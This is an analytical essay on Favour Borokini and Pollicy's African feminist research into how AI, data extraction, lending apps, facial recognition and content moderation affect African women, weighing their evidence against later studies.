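# Favour Borokini's African feminist approach to artificial intelligence and data

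## Who is Favour Borokini, and what makes her approach African feminist?

Favour Borokini is a Nigerian-trained lawyer and technology researcher who studies how artificial intelligence (AI) and its training data affect African women. Her main reports on the subject come from her time at Pollicy, a feminist collective in Kampala, Uganda, that researches data and technology. In 2022 she began a doctorate at the University of Nottingham in England.

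Borokini and her co-authors argue that companies and governments gather data from African women who have little say over its use, that this continues a colonial pattern, and that AI may deepen the discrimination these women already face. They call their approach Afrofeminist or African feminist, and use the terms interchangeably.

Borokini has a law degree from the University of Benin in Nigeria, according to Horizon Blog's *Favour Borokini Presents at Feminist Jurisprudence Annual Workshop, University of Oxford* (2025). She became interested in AI through the issue of violence against women. In an interview for Women in AI Ethics' *#IamthefutureofAI Series* (2022), she said she had thought technology was a good thing until 2020, when she saw a case of revenge pornography on Twitter and the comments shocked her. She read the work of Clare McGlynn, a professor at Durham University, on image-based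 abuse. Then she learned that people make deepfake pornography with machine learning, the branch of AI in which software finds patterns in examples, and her interest widened to AI as a whole.

Borokini then interned at Lighthouse3 and worked as a researcher at Tech Hive Advisory, a Nigerian consultancy, where she covered technology regulation across West Africa, telemedicine and data governance. She noticed that many people were writing about how AI could bring Africa an industrial revolution, but few about the damage it might do. Pollicy was doing the kind of research she had previously seen only from the UN and large international organisations, so she wrote to the woman who became her boss there and offered to contribute.

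Borokini has no technical degree, and she told Women in AI Ethics that she feels this limits her. But she also thinks a three-week ethics boot camp for engineers cannot replace four or five years of studying social science or the humanities, and that developers who never speak to "the average person in the markets" will not find out what the risks are. Her Pollicy reports fit that view, as they draw mostly on interviews, case studies and other people's research, with little testing of particular AI systems.

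At Nottingham she turned to the ethics of avatars, the digital figures that stand for a person online. She has also continued her interview work. According to Horizon Blog, she presented early findings at Oxford in June 2025 from a study of African women lawyers in the UK.

### Afrofeminism as Pollicy uses it

Pollicy takes its Afrofeminism from the Ugandan scholar Sylvia Tamale, author of *Decolonization and Afro-Feminism* (2020). *Principles of Afro-feminist AI Data*, a 2023 policy paper by Sinha and Zulfa that Borokini helped to conceive, draws from Tamale the idea that African women should build theories from their own varied lives and use them to challenge every form of domination they meet, particularly domination through patriarchy, race, sexuality and global imperialism. Tamale also calls for reconstruction, which Sinha and Zulfa describe as reclaiming African women's dignity, reasserting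 their self-determination and moving Western knowledge and culture out of the centre.

Reconstruction turns the theory into a programme for technology. A follower of Tamale who shows that a lending app discriminates against women also has to ask who should control the data, which languages the app should work in, and whose account of harm should count.

The African element lies more in where the analysis starts and whom it treats as an expert than in an emphasis on reconstruction. Sinha and Zulfa say Afrofeminism adds reconstruction to a Western feminism that mostly takes oppressive structures apart. That contrast is overstated, because Pollicy also borrows constructive tools from American writers. *Afrofeminist Data Futures* (Iyer, Chair and Achieng, 2021) relies heavily on "data feminism", a set of seven principles by Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein that includes examining power, considering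 context and making hidden labour visible.

In The Good Robot's podcast interview *Neema Iyer on Afrofeminist Approaches to AI Governance and Policy* (2022), Iyer, Pollicy's founder, said the phrase "woman of colour" implies a colourless woman somewhere who is the feminist movement's real subject. African feminism instead starts from African women's experience, a large part of which is colonialism. Iyer suggested that men and women in some places may have been on a more equal footing before Christianity and Islam brought a different worldview. She is also wary of equality as a goal. A poor man in Uganda has far fewer opportunities than a rich one, so she asks which man a woman is supposed to equal. She prefers to define feminism as freedom.

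An approach can be African and still fail women. In *Afro-feminist AI Governance* (2022), the transcript of a session at the UN's Internet Governance Forum, the Namibian researcher Kristophina Shilongo describes a conservation programme in her country. Its organisers appealed to Ubuntu, a southern African philosophy of mutual dependence, when they set up local control of shared resources, but they later realised that only men were benefiting.

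African feminists also rely on personal accounts, storytelling and indigenous knowledge. Iyer and colleagues object that the prestige of computation makes these sources look inferior. They acknowledge the replies that nobody can generalise from a handful of stories and that policymakers prefer statistics, and they propose combining the two kinds of evidence. That is sensible, but it leaves open what a researcher should do when the stories and the statistics conflict.

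### Four terms

*Datafication* means turning people, actions and things into digital data that someone can store, analyse and sell. Sinha and Zulfa distinguish it from digitisation, such as scanning a paper file, which makes an existing record readable by machine. Datafication creates a record of something that nobody had treated as data before. A woman creates such a record when she starts entering her periods in a phone app instead of keeping track of them in her head.

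*Data extraction* is the collection of data from people who have little say over its use and receive little of its value. Iyer and colleagues give the example of SafeBoda, a ride-hailing app in Uganda. Uganda's National Information Technology Authority found that the company had disclosed users' names, email addresses, telephone numbers and details of their phones to CleverTap, an American firm. Iyer and colleagues write that SafeBoda "sold" the data, but the finding they cite is only that the company disclosed it. Either way, users did not know that their information was going to a foreign company.

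*Data colonialism* is an interpretation of such cases, the claim that data extraction continues colonial patterns of taking resources and holding power. Iyer and colleagues, who also use the term "digital colonialism", cite scholars who compare technology companies' rush into Africa to the Scramble for Africa, the European partition of the continent in the late nineteenth century. Iyer told The Good Robot that telephone operators probably hold the biggest datasets in Africa and that most of these operators belong to foreign companies, so the record of a call within Kampala may be an asset for owners abroad. She mentioned owners in India, France and South Africa. The comparison therefore works better as a point about ownership and control than as a charge against the West alone, and Iyer and colleagues acknowledge that Western companies are not the only ones extracting data.

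*Intersectionality*, a term from the American legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, is the idea that disadvantages such as sex, race, religion and poverty combine into harms that none of them explains alone. At the IGF session, Shilongo gave the example of a chatbot for victims of domestic violence. Many women in southern Africa live with their abuser and share his phone because they don't have their own, so using the chatbot may put them in more danger. A designer who considered only violence or only poverty could miss this.

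### From data to AI

Pollicy's reports on AI grew out of its work on data. Their closest forerunner is *Afrofeminist Data Futures*, which Pollicy published in March 2021 and which Borokini did not co-author. Iyer and colleagues asked how far African feminist movements use data, what hinders them, and how social media companies could help. They reviewed earlier research and identified more than 120 feminist organisations in sub-Saharan Africa. They then interviewed 20 people in English, French and Portuguese and held four online focus groups. Five feminist organisations advised them on the study's design and on whom to approach.

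Every movement they spoke to used social media in its work. Using data was harder, and they list ten obstacles. Some groups had collected data but had nobody who could process it. Participants from French- and Portuguese-speaking countries were less prepared than those from English-speaking ones. Large national surveys happen only every four or five years, often with foreign funding. One interviewee said that collecting new data was quicker than asking the government for it. Donors demanded a lot of evidence but often would not pay for research.

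The missing data are often separate figures for women and men. Iyer and colleagues cite a 2019 Data2X study, which found such figures for only 52 per cent of the relevant indicators in the national databases of 15 African countries. A focus group participant pointed out that people state their sex when they register a SIM card, yet telephone companies tell researchers they have no breakdown by gender. In that case the companies have the information, but either nobody has put it into usable form or the companies do not care to.

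Not everyone wanted more data, however. A respondent from a trans movement wanted data so that society would count and accept trans people. Others feared surveillance, leaks and the distress women might feel when asked to retell traumatic events. Iyer and colleagues use D'Ignazio and Klein's term for this, the "paradox of exposure", in which data that make a group visible to people who might help it also expose it to people who might harm it.

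The recommendations partly meet both wishes. Iyer and colleagues want governments to consider setting up independent data centres with open and verifiable data, and feminist groups to pool the data they collect. They also want funders to pay for data training and feminist research, and social media companies to hire feminists, consider business models in which users share ownership of knowledge, and employ moderators who know local languages and cultures. The data centre proposal is the weakest. A few interviewees distrusted official statistics because they thought governments could manipulate them, so a centre set up by a government would have to prove it was independent. Open data are also hard to reconcile with another of the paper's aims, African women's full control over their personal data. Publishing only totals would help, but even totals can identify people in a very small group.

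The study draws on a small sample of people who already organise and who could join an online discussion. One of them called internet access "a bit bourgeois" and counted herself among the privileged. The interviews can therefore show what kinds of obstacles feminist organisers meet, but not how common each one is or what women outside the movements think.

Later in 2021 Pollicy launched a series of three papers on African women in AI. The series kept the earlier study's concern with colonial history and unequal power, and the principle that women are experts on their own lives. Its focus moved from the data that feminist organisations need to the AI systems that other people build and deploy, so it also covered automated decisions about loans, visas and online speech, and women with no link to any movement.

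The series opens with Pollicy's *Engendering AI* (2021), a survey of existing uses of AI in Africa, the conditions that help or hinder innovation there, and the ethical concerns for women. The survey found that AI could drive growth in finance, agriculture and healthcare, but that the industry remained concentrated in North America, Europe and Asia, with Africa underrepresented. Borokini, Nyamwire and colleagues (2022) look back on the survey in *Encoded Biases & Future Imaginaries* and add the warning that uneven development could leave African women out or make their situation worse.

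*Engendering AI* makes a forecast about African women. As Borokini, Nyamwire and colleagues (2022) later summarised it in *Pivots, Perseverances & Pleasures*, they "could be significantly affected" by AI because race, sex and other parts of their identity combine. Iyer told The Good Robot that the harms of AI in richer countries had not yet appeared in Africa, which explains the cautious wording. She saw this as a chance to decide what Africans want from AI before governments buy it. The chapter on gender takes up about two of the report's 22 pages, compared with about five on the obstacles to innovation. *Engendering AI* is best read as a guide to where to look for harm, and the case that AI harms African women has to rest on later work.

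The other two papers cover parts of that map. *Encoded Biases & Future Imaginaries*, published in February 2022, examines the benefits and threats of AI for African women who use it. *Pivots, Perseverances & Pleasures*, published later that year, examines the women who make AI, drawing on interviews with eleven of them in eight countries.

### Who did what

Accounts of who led the series differ. Pollicy's own web page on the project, *African Women in AI*, states that Sandra Nabulega led the research when it began in 2021, while a later profile of Borokini names her as the leader. The reading list that accompanies the Good Robot interview credits *Engendering AI* to Borokini, Nabulega and Garnett Achieng. Borokini is the first author of both 2022 papers, and Nabulega is not an author of either. Most likely, Nabulega started the project and Borokini took it over, although neither account mentions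 a handover.

Borokini wrote *Encoded Biases & Future Imaginaries* with Bonnita Nyamwire, Achieng and Iyer, and *Pivots, Perseverances & Pleasures* with Nyamwire, Iyer and Meital Kupfer. Achieng and Iyer had both written *Afrofeminist Data Futures*, which helps explain why the AI papers share so much with it.

*Principles of Afro-feminist AI Data* is harder to attribute. Its credits page lists Amber Sinha and Bobina Zulfa under "research and writing", Borokini and Zulfa under concept, and Iyer under review. The website of the paper's funder, AI4D, omits Sinha and credits the paper to Zulfa and Borokini (2023). The credits page is more credible because it separates the tasks and comes from the people who did them. The IGF transcript also supports it. At that 2022 session, Zulfa presented an Afro-feminist framework for governing AI as work in progress, and Sinha sat on the panel as a director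 of research. The paper's ideas are therefore partly Borokini's, but the wording and choice of cases are Sinha and Zulfa's.

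## How do data extraction and automated systems harm African women?

In *Encoded Biases & Future Imaginaries*, Borokini and colleagues trace the harm to colonial rule. Europe's Industrial Revolution set off a scramble for colonies and raw materials, which the colonial powers monopolised, impoverishing many African societies and weakening their customs and authorities. Women had been economic, social and political leaders, but lost much of that standing as the colonisers exploited Africans and imposed European ideas about a woman's place. The effects have lasted, and women across the continent still hold fewer positions of authority. Developers now bring AI into these unequal societies, and Borokini and colleagues fear that it will deepen gender stereotypes and confine women to narrower roles.

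Old restrictions on women survive in law. Land ownership rules, often left over from colonial rule, make it harder for women to farm. In Nigeria, the immigration service used to require married women to submit a letter of consent from their husbands when applying for a passport. The government defended the requirement as a way of preserving a husband's authority over his wife, but the Federal High Court struck it down in 2009.

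Nigeria was still enforcing that rule almost fifty years after independence from Britain, so colonial history cannot be the whole explanation. Borokini and colleagues also cover the history of a continent in one paragraph, without comparing places where colonial rule took different forms. But the danger they see in AI doesn't depend on the exact history, which matters more for deciding who is responsible. If a lender's software marks down applicants who own no land, it will disadvantage women whether a colonial law or an older custom kept them from owning it.

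### Extraction and consent

Sinha and Zulfa argue that consent is legitimate only between people who are free and equal. They are responding to companies, which usually defend data extraction by saying that users agreed to it. They borrow this test from feminist work on sexual violence, which looks at the power relations behind a "yes" as well as the word itself. A woman who opens an app must accept all of the company's standard terms or go without the service. Her acceptance shows that she wanted the service, but not that she was happy for the company to profile her or pass on her data. Many users also can't understand the terms, or get so many requests for consent that they stop reading them.

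But people can validly consent to a contract they can't negotiate, as they do when they buy a bus ticket. Whether consent is valid also depends on how badly the person needs the service, whether she has an alternative, and whether she knows what she is agreeing to. Sinha and Zulfa's examples are stronger on some of these points than on others. They cite a 2022 Mozilla Foundation review that put privacy warnings on 18 of 25 popular period and pregnancy trackers. Many such apps share intimate data with advertisers under unclear or deceptive terms, and a user can't agree to something she doesn't know about. Removing names doesn't fully solve this, because a company can still use the pooled data to sort women into profiles.

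Ugandans need the country's digital identity card for healthcare, welfare payments and SIM registration, so they can hardly refuse it. But many of the people in Sinha and Zulfa's example were harmed more by exclusion than by data extraction. They wanted the card and couldn't get it, because registration was too far away or cost too much.

Sinha and Zulfa's account of data colonialism covers minerals and labour as well as data. They point to women and children in the Democratic Republic of Congo who earn a dollar or two a day digging cobalt for batteries, and Kenyan workers who earned about $1.32 an hour labelling violent and sexual material for OpenAI. In their view, the firms that own the data and the computers keep most of the wealth, while Africans supply the materials.

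An earlier paper, *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (Birhane, 2020), draws a sharper comparison with colonialism. Birhane argues that corporations lead the new colonialism through software, whereas governments usually led the old one through force, and that both treat people as raw material. In 2016, for example, Facebook announced that it was mapping the population of most of Africa from satellite images and other data. Birhane objects that the company gave itself the authority to decide what counts as knowledge about the continent. She is equally critical of digital lending, which she sees as a way for distant shareholders to profit from the permanent debt of the poor.

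Birhane objects to the business model of the large technology companies, not to AI itself or even to AI from the West. She praises a tool that a Kenyan researcher and her team developed to diagnose disease in cassava plants, and she wants better data on gender inequality in Ethiopia. She is mainly concerned with poor and marginalised communities in general, whereas Pollicy's research centres on women.

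The Pollicy authors are also more willing to blame Africans. Sinha and Zulfa say that African start-ups and governments hold power over the people whose data they collect, as the large foreign companies do. Birhane's own example supports them, since she reports that Vodafone, a British company, controlled 40 per cent of the Kenyan telephone operator Safaricom, while Kenya's government owned 35 per cent. Borokini and colleagues add that African governments have worked with the Chinese firms CloudWalk and Huawei on facial recognition. Sinha and Zulfa suggest that start-ups learned from the large companies to see intrusive practices as normal, which is plausible, but they give no example.

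### Lending apps

Many African women have little or no record of formal borrowing, which lenders call a thin file, so a bank may turn them away. Lending apps will offer them small loans immediately and judge them by the data on their phones, as Global Voices' *Kenyan money lending apps invade borrowers' privacy to recover debts* (2024) describes.

Software then turns the data into a score. Borokini and colleagues list some of the things lenders have looked at: the number of selfies on the phone, the games installed, the videos made each month, the contact list and the results of digital personality tests. Birhane mentions browsing history, location and spending on airtime. The borrower doesn't find out how much each of these counted. Sinha and Zulfa point out that she has no way to appeal if she is refused.

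If a woman misses a loan payment, the lender may go after her friends and family. Paradigm Initiative's *An Analysis of Data Practices of Digital Lending Applications in Africa* (2022), which covers 19 countries, describes lenders who take contact lists in exchange for loans and publicly shame borrowers to collect debts. According to eNCA's *Digital loan sharks prey on inflation-hit Nigerians*, one Nigerian organisation received at least 1,300 complaints about predatory loan apps. One woman said that a lender had sent her contacts a fake obituary and a real nude photograph after someone accessed her phone remotely. Borokini and colleagues also cite a press report attributing suicides and divorces to Kenyan lending apps, but such a report cannot show how far the apps caused them.

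Borokini and colleagues report that 32 per cent of the lending firms in a 2021 Nigerian study used machine learning or AI to score borrowers, and that only one firm disclosed this in its privacy notice, although the law required it. The study, *Digital Lending*, was by Tech Hive Advisory, the consultancy where Borokini had worked. Its researchers used only publicly available information, so they could have missed firms that did not make their use of AI public, and the true share may have been higher.

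The finding is good evidence of secrecy, but not that the scores were unfair to women, because it includes no comparison of women's results with men's. The harassment also doesn't depend on AI, since a debt collector with a list of phone numbers can shame a borrower without machine learning.

Automated scoring has probably become more common since then. TechCabal, a technology news site, reports that Nigeria had 400 digital lenders in September 2025 and that most use machine learning on smartphone data. Mondaq's *Beyond Credit Scores* quotes a lower figure from the Central Bank of Nigeria, that about 37.5 per cent of Nigerian fintechs use AI for credit scoring and risk assessment. Both can be right, since many fintechs don't lend. For the same reason, the increase from 32 to 37.5 per cent isn't evidence of a trend.

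The privacy risks persist. A 2026 study of predatory Android loan apps by Olawale Akanji, a doctoral student at Boston University, found risks to the data and even the safety of millions of users. Regulators have begun to respond. Nigeria issued new rules for digital lenders in 2025, which Ndlovu and Suleiman (2025) assess from a human rights standpoint in *Digital Policy Digest No 2 of 2025*. In *Strengthening Resilience and Financial Health through Digital Credit* (2026), GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, concedes that slow regulation let predatory lenders spread, but reports that supervision is improving.

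### Do the scores discriminate against women?

Newer work addresses this question directly, with conflicting results. In July 2026 CIPIT, the technology law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, published *Data Curation and AI*, a review of how the choice and labelling of data introduce gender bias into AI. Its main evidence on credit is a 2025 simulation by Simon Suwanzy Dzreke and Semefa Elikplim Dzreke, who invented matched profiles of small businesses with equivalent finances and ran them through credit-scoring models associated with African fintech markets. The profiles differed in features that tend to go with the owner's sex, such as sector, business network and leadership style. The models approved the female-coded profiles 37.2 percentage points less often.

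CIPIT explains how lending software can disadvantage women even when it has no data on gender. Women entrepreneurs often have less formal collateral, cluster in certain sectors and rely on community savings groups or similar networks. A model that treats these features as signs of risk will wrongly score the effects of past exclusion as poor creditworthiness. The women it rejects then can't build the credit history that would help them next time. *Encoded Biases & Future Imaginaries* makes a historical argument that depends on this mechanism but doesn't spell it out.

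By contrast, Singhal and ElShazly (2026) found that women in Zambia had slightly higher credit scores than men after controlling for behaviour and demographic factors. Their report for the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, *Cracking the Credit Code*, analysed more than a million real microloan applications to Eshandi, a lender that scores people on their mobile money records. Women also came back more often, with 25 per cent of female borrowers having four or more loans, compared with 22 per cent of men.

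The simulation is weaker evidence about what lenders do, because its result depends on which features its designers coded as female. The Zambian data record real decisions, but they come from one lender, which began by serving only women and supplied the data itself. They also leave out women who never applied. The products differ too, and a model based on a person's mobile money use may not penalise the things that count against a small business. On this evidence, automated scoring can discriminate against African women, but it doesn't do so everywhere, and some women get credit that a bank would have refused them.

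Even fair scores would not settle the complaint about extraction. Eshandi looks at school fees, fuel purchases and betting, and treats customers who bet frequently as a higher risk. Singhal and ElShazly warn that consent and privacy are particularly weak where women share phones. A husband who bets from a shared account could lower his wife's score without either of them knowing. One company told the researchers that it had not yet formally checked for gender fairness.

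### Visas, spyware and chatbots

From 2015 the UK Home Office used an algorithm to rate visa applications green, amber or red, for low, medium or high risk. Officials regularly updated it with data on known immigration abuses. The independent inspector of borders and immigration warned a parliamentary inquiry that it might become "a de facto decision-making tool", with officers relying on general indicators instead of judging each case on its merits. The inquiry's 2019 report found visa processing inconsistent and highly discriminatory against Africans. The Home Office later announced it would stop using the tool.

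Borokini and colleagues use the case to argue that African women may lose the chance to travel and never learn why. The sorting and the discrimination against Africans are documented. But people also take part in visa decisions, and the cited evidence does not show how much of the discrimination came from the tool, or that women fared worse than men. Borokini and colleagues also suggest that other governments may be using similar tools, which is a reasonable but unconfirmed suspicion, since such systems are secret.

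Spyware's harm to individual women is much clearer. Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO, lets governments monitor a person through her phone. While Hajar Raissouni, a Moroccan journalist, was under arrest in 2019, her interrogators told her things she thought nobody could know without reading her diary. Newspapers published private conversations, relatives and friends avoided her and her husband, and the couple left the country. Someone also used Pegasus to hack the phone of Carine Kanimba, whose father, Paul Rusesabagina, inspired the film *Hotel Rwanda* and was later detained by Rwanda's government.

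According to a journalist whose organisation worked on the Pegasus investigation, a third of the potential targets in the Middle East and North Africa were women, so most were probably men. The case that spyware harms women in particular rests on its consequences, because exposure of a woman's private life can lead to sexual abuse, blackmail and isolation. Borokini and colleagues make a similar point about Apple AirTags, small tracking devices that stalkers have hidden on women or in their cars. We can learn little about AI from either technology, however, because Pegasus steals information and an AirTag reports a location, and both would be dangerous without machine learning.

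The argument about chatbots does concern AI, but the harm it describes is mostly conjecture. Companies often give chatbots and voice assistants a female name, voice or appearance. Borokini and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis of 1,375 chatbots, which found that female designs predominated, particularly in customer service, sales and brand representation. Assistants such as Siri and Alexa stay polite when users abuse them. Borokini and colleagues worry that people will come to expect the same of women, and that imported assistants will introduce foreign sexist values.

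The design pattern is well documented, but they offer no study showing that talking to such an assistant changed African users' attitudes. The influence of foreign values is also hard to separate from that of local ones, because a customer who already expects women to be patient and obliging may find the chatbot familiar.

*Encoded Biases & Future Imaginaries* is a literature review, and much of the evidence available when Borokini and her co-authors wrote it came from Britain, India or the United States. That evidence can show what harms a technology is capable of causing, but not how often African women suffer them.

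### What women gain

Borokini and colleagues also describe real or likely benefits of AI in health. The Ghanaian company minoHealth AI Labs offers help diagnosing cancer, pneumonia and other conditions. CHIL AI, a Ugandan company founded by Shamim Nabuuma Kaliisa, provides consultations, referrals and drug orders through a chatbot, and they report that it served more than 700,000 women in over ten countries during the pandemic. Apps that track headaches or menstrual cycles help women describe their symptoms to doctors who might otherwise dismiss them. Sinha and Zulfa use the same kind of app as an example of data extraction. Both accounts can be right, since a woman may get better care from her records while the company sells what it learns from them.

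In farming, they say AI helps women identify crop diseases and test whether soil is suitable. In Senegal, Fatoumata Thiam is researching irrigation systems that automatically release the right amount of water. In finance, credit scoring threatens borrowers' privacy but also lets lenders reach women whom banks have ignored.

Most of these examples describe what a service offers, and few measure what women gained from it. Borokini and colleagues also quote a UN Women policy brief, which found that women's farms produce less because women have worse access to labour, high-yield crops, pesticide and fertiliser, not because they farm less efficiently. In the farming example, an app can identify a maize disease, but the farmer still has to be able to afford the treatment.

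### Online safety and digital identity

The evidence that African women face widespread abuse online is now fairly strong. In one of several surveys that CIPIT brings together, 28 per cent of women interviewed in Kenya, Senegal, Uganda, South Africa and Ethiopia had experienced online violence. In another, more than half of the women surveyed about Kenya's 2022 election had experienced hate speech, disinformation, sexual harassment or other abuse through technology. Both surveys come from Pollicy, so they support the feminist case but are not independent of it. Separately, the Inter-Parliamentary Union found that 46 per cent of the women members of parliament it surveyed in Africa had experienced attacks.

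These figures show the conditions in which platforms use automated moderation, which often works poorly in African languages. CIPIT says they do not show that AI caused the abuse. AI does give abusers new tools such as deepfakes, the problem that first drew Borokini to the subject, but the surveys don't show how much of the abuse involved them.

The best evidence on digital identity concerns women who are never enrolled. A panel at a 2021 conference heard that eight million fewer women than men in Nigeria had a national identification number. World Bank researchers found that the reasons included childcare, needing someone's permission to enrol, missing documents, long journeys and unofficial fees. A 2025 study of ten African countries, edited by Gbenga Sesan and Tony Roberts, similarly found that cost, illiteracy, disability and poor infrastructure keep marginalised people out of biometric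 systems.

Facial recognition may add errors, particularly for darker-skinned women, but the barriers to registration would remain even if the software worked perfectly. CIPIT warns that these barriers may also affect later systems, because women who don't register are less visible in the administrative data that governments use to design public services. Services based on those data may also serve these women poorly.

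## Why are African women missing from datasets and AI teams, and would including them be enough?

Even after a woman has enrolled in a digital system, it may serve her badly if its developers trained it on too few people like her. Borokini and colleagues describe this problem in facial recognition, which lacks photographs of dark-skinned women, and in social media moderation, which lacks text in African languages.

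### Faces

A facial recognition program turns each photograph into numbers and uses them to score how similar two faces are. It reports a match if the score exceeds a threshold set by the operator. A false match links two different people and may lead police to the wrong woman. A missed match fails to link two photographs of the same person, which could hold up a traveller at a border or lock a student out of an online exam.

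When a group has too few images in the training data, a face recognition program's similarity scores for that group can shift, making false matches more common, according to *FRTE Demographics*, a summary of tests by the US standards institute NIST. Missed matches depend more on the photograph. Poor lighting can hide the features of a dark-skinned face, and more training data may not solve that problem.

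The best-known study in this area, *Gender Shades* (2018) by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph and found higher error rates for darker-skinned women. Buolamwini said that as skin tones got darker, the chance of a correct answer "came close to a coin toss". Borokini and colleagues present this as evidence of bias in facial recognition, but the programs only classified faces and didn't identify people.

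Later tests did cover identification, and in 2019 NIST reported that false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. In good-quality photographs, these rates were highest for West African, East African and East Asian people. Rates of missed matches usually differed by a factor of less than three. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) cites research that found larger errors for some subgroups, such as older African women.

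More recent figures come from the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which reports a test of the software that British police use to search custody photographs. Researchers searched about 180,000 images for 401 volunteers, 60 of them Black women, reusing photographs from a 2022 test of another program. When the volunteer was not in the database and the threshold was 0.8, the program wrongly returned a candidate in 9.9 per cent of searches for Black women, compared with 0.4 per cent for Black men and 0.04 per cent for white people. This is a clear case of intersectionality, since neither the average for all women (3.8 per cent) nor the average for all Black people (5.5 per cent) shows how badly the program did on Black women.

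At a threshold of 0.9 the false matches disappeared, but the program missed more of the people it should have found. It identified 87 per cent of the Black volunteers in the database, compared with 91 per cent of the white volunteers and 98 per cent of the Asian volunteers.

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that police chiefs had known about the bias since September 2024. They raised the threshold for a possible match, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision a month later because forces complained of getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56 to 14 per cent. Whatever had caused the bias, it continued because the police put getting more leads ahead of reducing errors.

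Better software exists. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* quotes the manufacturer as saying that later versions have much less bias. The Home Office has also bought a replacement from Idemia. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), that program made no errors for any group within a certain range of thresholds. At a much stricter setting, it identified 90.2 per cent of Black women and 95.3 per cent of Black men. However, most of the test photographs were good, while the pictures police search with vary in quality.

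Large errors on Black women are therefore avoidable, at least in good conditions. But these tests covered people in Britain, so they do not measure how often African banks or police forces misidentify African women.

### "Digitally-enabled colourism"

Borokini and colleagues suggest that the drop in accuracy for darker-skinned women could be regarded as "digitally-enabled colourism". They take the word colourism from the American novelist Alice Walker, who used it in 1983 for prejudice or preference among people of the same race based on their colour. In Africa, paler skin has long been associated with wealth. They mention *Skin*, a documentary by the Nigerian actress Beverly Naya, which showed that darker-skinned actresses get less exposure and fewer economic opportunities. Several African countries have banned skin lighteners, but Borokini and colleagues doubt the bans will work if AI keeps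 favouring lighter skin.

They also write that 77 per cent of Nigerian women regularly use skin lighteners. They attribute this to a 2011 World Health Organisation report but cite a 2018 article about it, and they don't describe the survey or its sample. The figure is too poorly supported to rely on, and the argument about software doesn't depend on it.

The evidence fits racial bias better than colourism, though the comparison with colourism is suggestive. Borokini and colleagues' other main example is Twitter's image-cropping program, which in 2020 cut dark-skinned people out of pictures in favour of white people. The British tests also compare ethnic groups rather than shades of skin. In the NIST tests, East Asian faces had high false match rates too, so dark skin can't be the whole explanation. *Gender Shades* comes closest to showing colourism because it compared skin tones. To demonstrate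 colourism in Walker's sense, researchers would have to compare lighter- and darker-skinned women from the same African population.

### When accuracy helps the wrong people

More African faces in the training data might reduce these errors. But Borokini and colleagues warn that where police and soldiers are brutal, accurate facial recognition may be more dangerous than inaccurate recognition, because it helps them find the people they want to target. They give the example of Muslim women in Kenya, who belong to a religious minority and sometimes an ethnic one. Many Kenyans see the hijab as a symbol of terror, and the state treats Somali women as a security risk because of their male relatives, so even a correct match could bring a Muslim woman under suspicion.

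An invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose police scan the faces of 10,000 women, 50 of whom are activists on a watchlist. They then switch to a system that detects 98 per cent of the people on the list, up from 60 per cent, and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else, down from 1 per cent.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Activists found, out of 50 | 30 | 49 |
| Other women wrongly flagged, out of 9,950 | about 100 | about 10 |
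| Activists as a share of all women flagged | about 23% | about 83% |

The new system spares about 90 women a false accusation and exposes 19 more activists. Whether that makes it better depends on who is on the list and what the police do to them. An auditor who measured only accuracy would call it better in every respect. Almost everyone would agree if the list contained human traffickers, and Borokini and colleagues note that police do use facial recognition to arrest traffickers and trace the children they exploit.

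African governments already use the technology against critics. Wairagala Wakabi, who co-edited a study of 11 African countries, says in the CIVICUS interview *AI* (2026) that their governments have spent more than $2 billion on surveillance systems, mostly from Chinese companies. In Uganda and Zimbabwe, the authorities use these systems to identify activists, opposition leaders and protesters, even after protests have ended. Wakabi adds that none of the 11 countries has a legal framework that adequately protects people's rights, and that buyers still depend on foreign vendors for upgrades. The interview does not give separate figures for women.

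*Nairobi to Get Facial Recognition Cameras First* (Kamau, 2026) reports that Kenya plans to go further by connecting its national registration database to facial recognition cameras in six cities, starting with Nairobi. The government says this will help police detect crime. For women who have struggled to get an identity card, inclusion could then mean that the record that gives them access to public services also lets police recognise them in the street.

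### Languages

A moderation program learns to recognise abuse from examples that people have labelled. If it has few examples in a language, it may miss threats that any speaker would understand, or fall back on a list of forbidden words and remove harmless posts. Borokini and colleagues worry about both errors. A platform may fail to detect abuse aimed at a woman in her own language, and may delete her post about a crime because it looks violent. Platforms also sometimes shadowban posts, hiding them without telling the author, and have restricted hashtags such as #lesbian.

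Automated moderation covers fewer than 20 of Africa's about 2,000 languages, according to Chamisa (2026) in *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation knows fewer than 20*. Human moderators don't necessarily fill the gap. Chamisa describes Bereket Tsegay, a TikTok moderator who spent his days watching videos he did not understand. Kiswahili, which more than 100 million people speak, is one of the few African languages with human moderation.

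Newer datasets are beginning to help. *AfriHate* (2025), by Muhammad and colleagues, contains hate speech and abusive language in 15 African languages, labelled by native speakers who know the local culture. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that the programs Muhammad and colleagues tested performed very differently across languages. Many Africans also switch between languages within a post, but most safety tests include no mixed-language text.

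Muhammad and colleagues blame poor moderation on a shortage of good data and the exclusion of local communities from collecting it, labelling it and moderating posts. They add that moderation has often centred on prominent people while large hate campaigns against minorities went unnoticed. A platform could therefore have the data it needs and still neglect the people most at risk. Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025), in *Think Outside the Data*, also attribute failures in such languages to colonial biases and systemic problems as well as missing data. CDT's *Content Moderation in the Global South* (2025), which compares four regions and includes Kiswahili and Maghrebi Arabic, adds that each language has its own history, so a method that works in one may not suit another.

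Borokini and colleagues' main example of a better approach is Masakhane, a grassroots network of researchers who develop language technology for Africa. Nigerian members have translated their own writings, including religious stories and university theses, into Yoruba and Igbo. A Namibian member holds sessions with Damara speakers to collect phrases about traditional clothing, songs and prayers. In South Africa, a parliamentary translator and a language technologist have made the parliament's multilingual records easier to use.

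Borokini and colleagues hope that this work will also improve moderation. It may, because a program that can process Yoruba is more likely to recognise a threat in Yoruba. But a collection of prayers and theses contains few insults, so somebody still has to gather and label examples of abuse, as Muhammad and colleagues did. None of these results shows how well moderation protects women in particular.

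### The women who build AI

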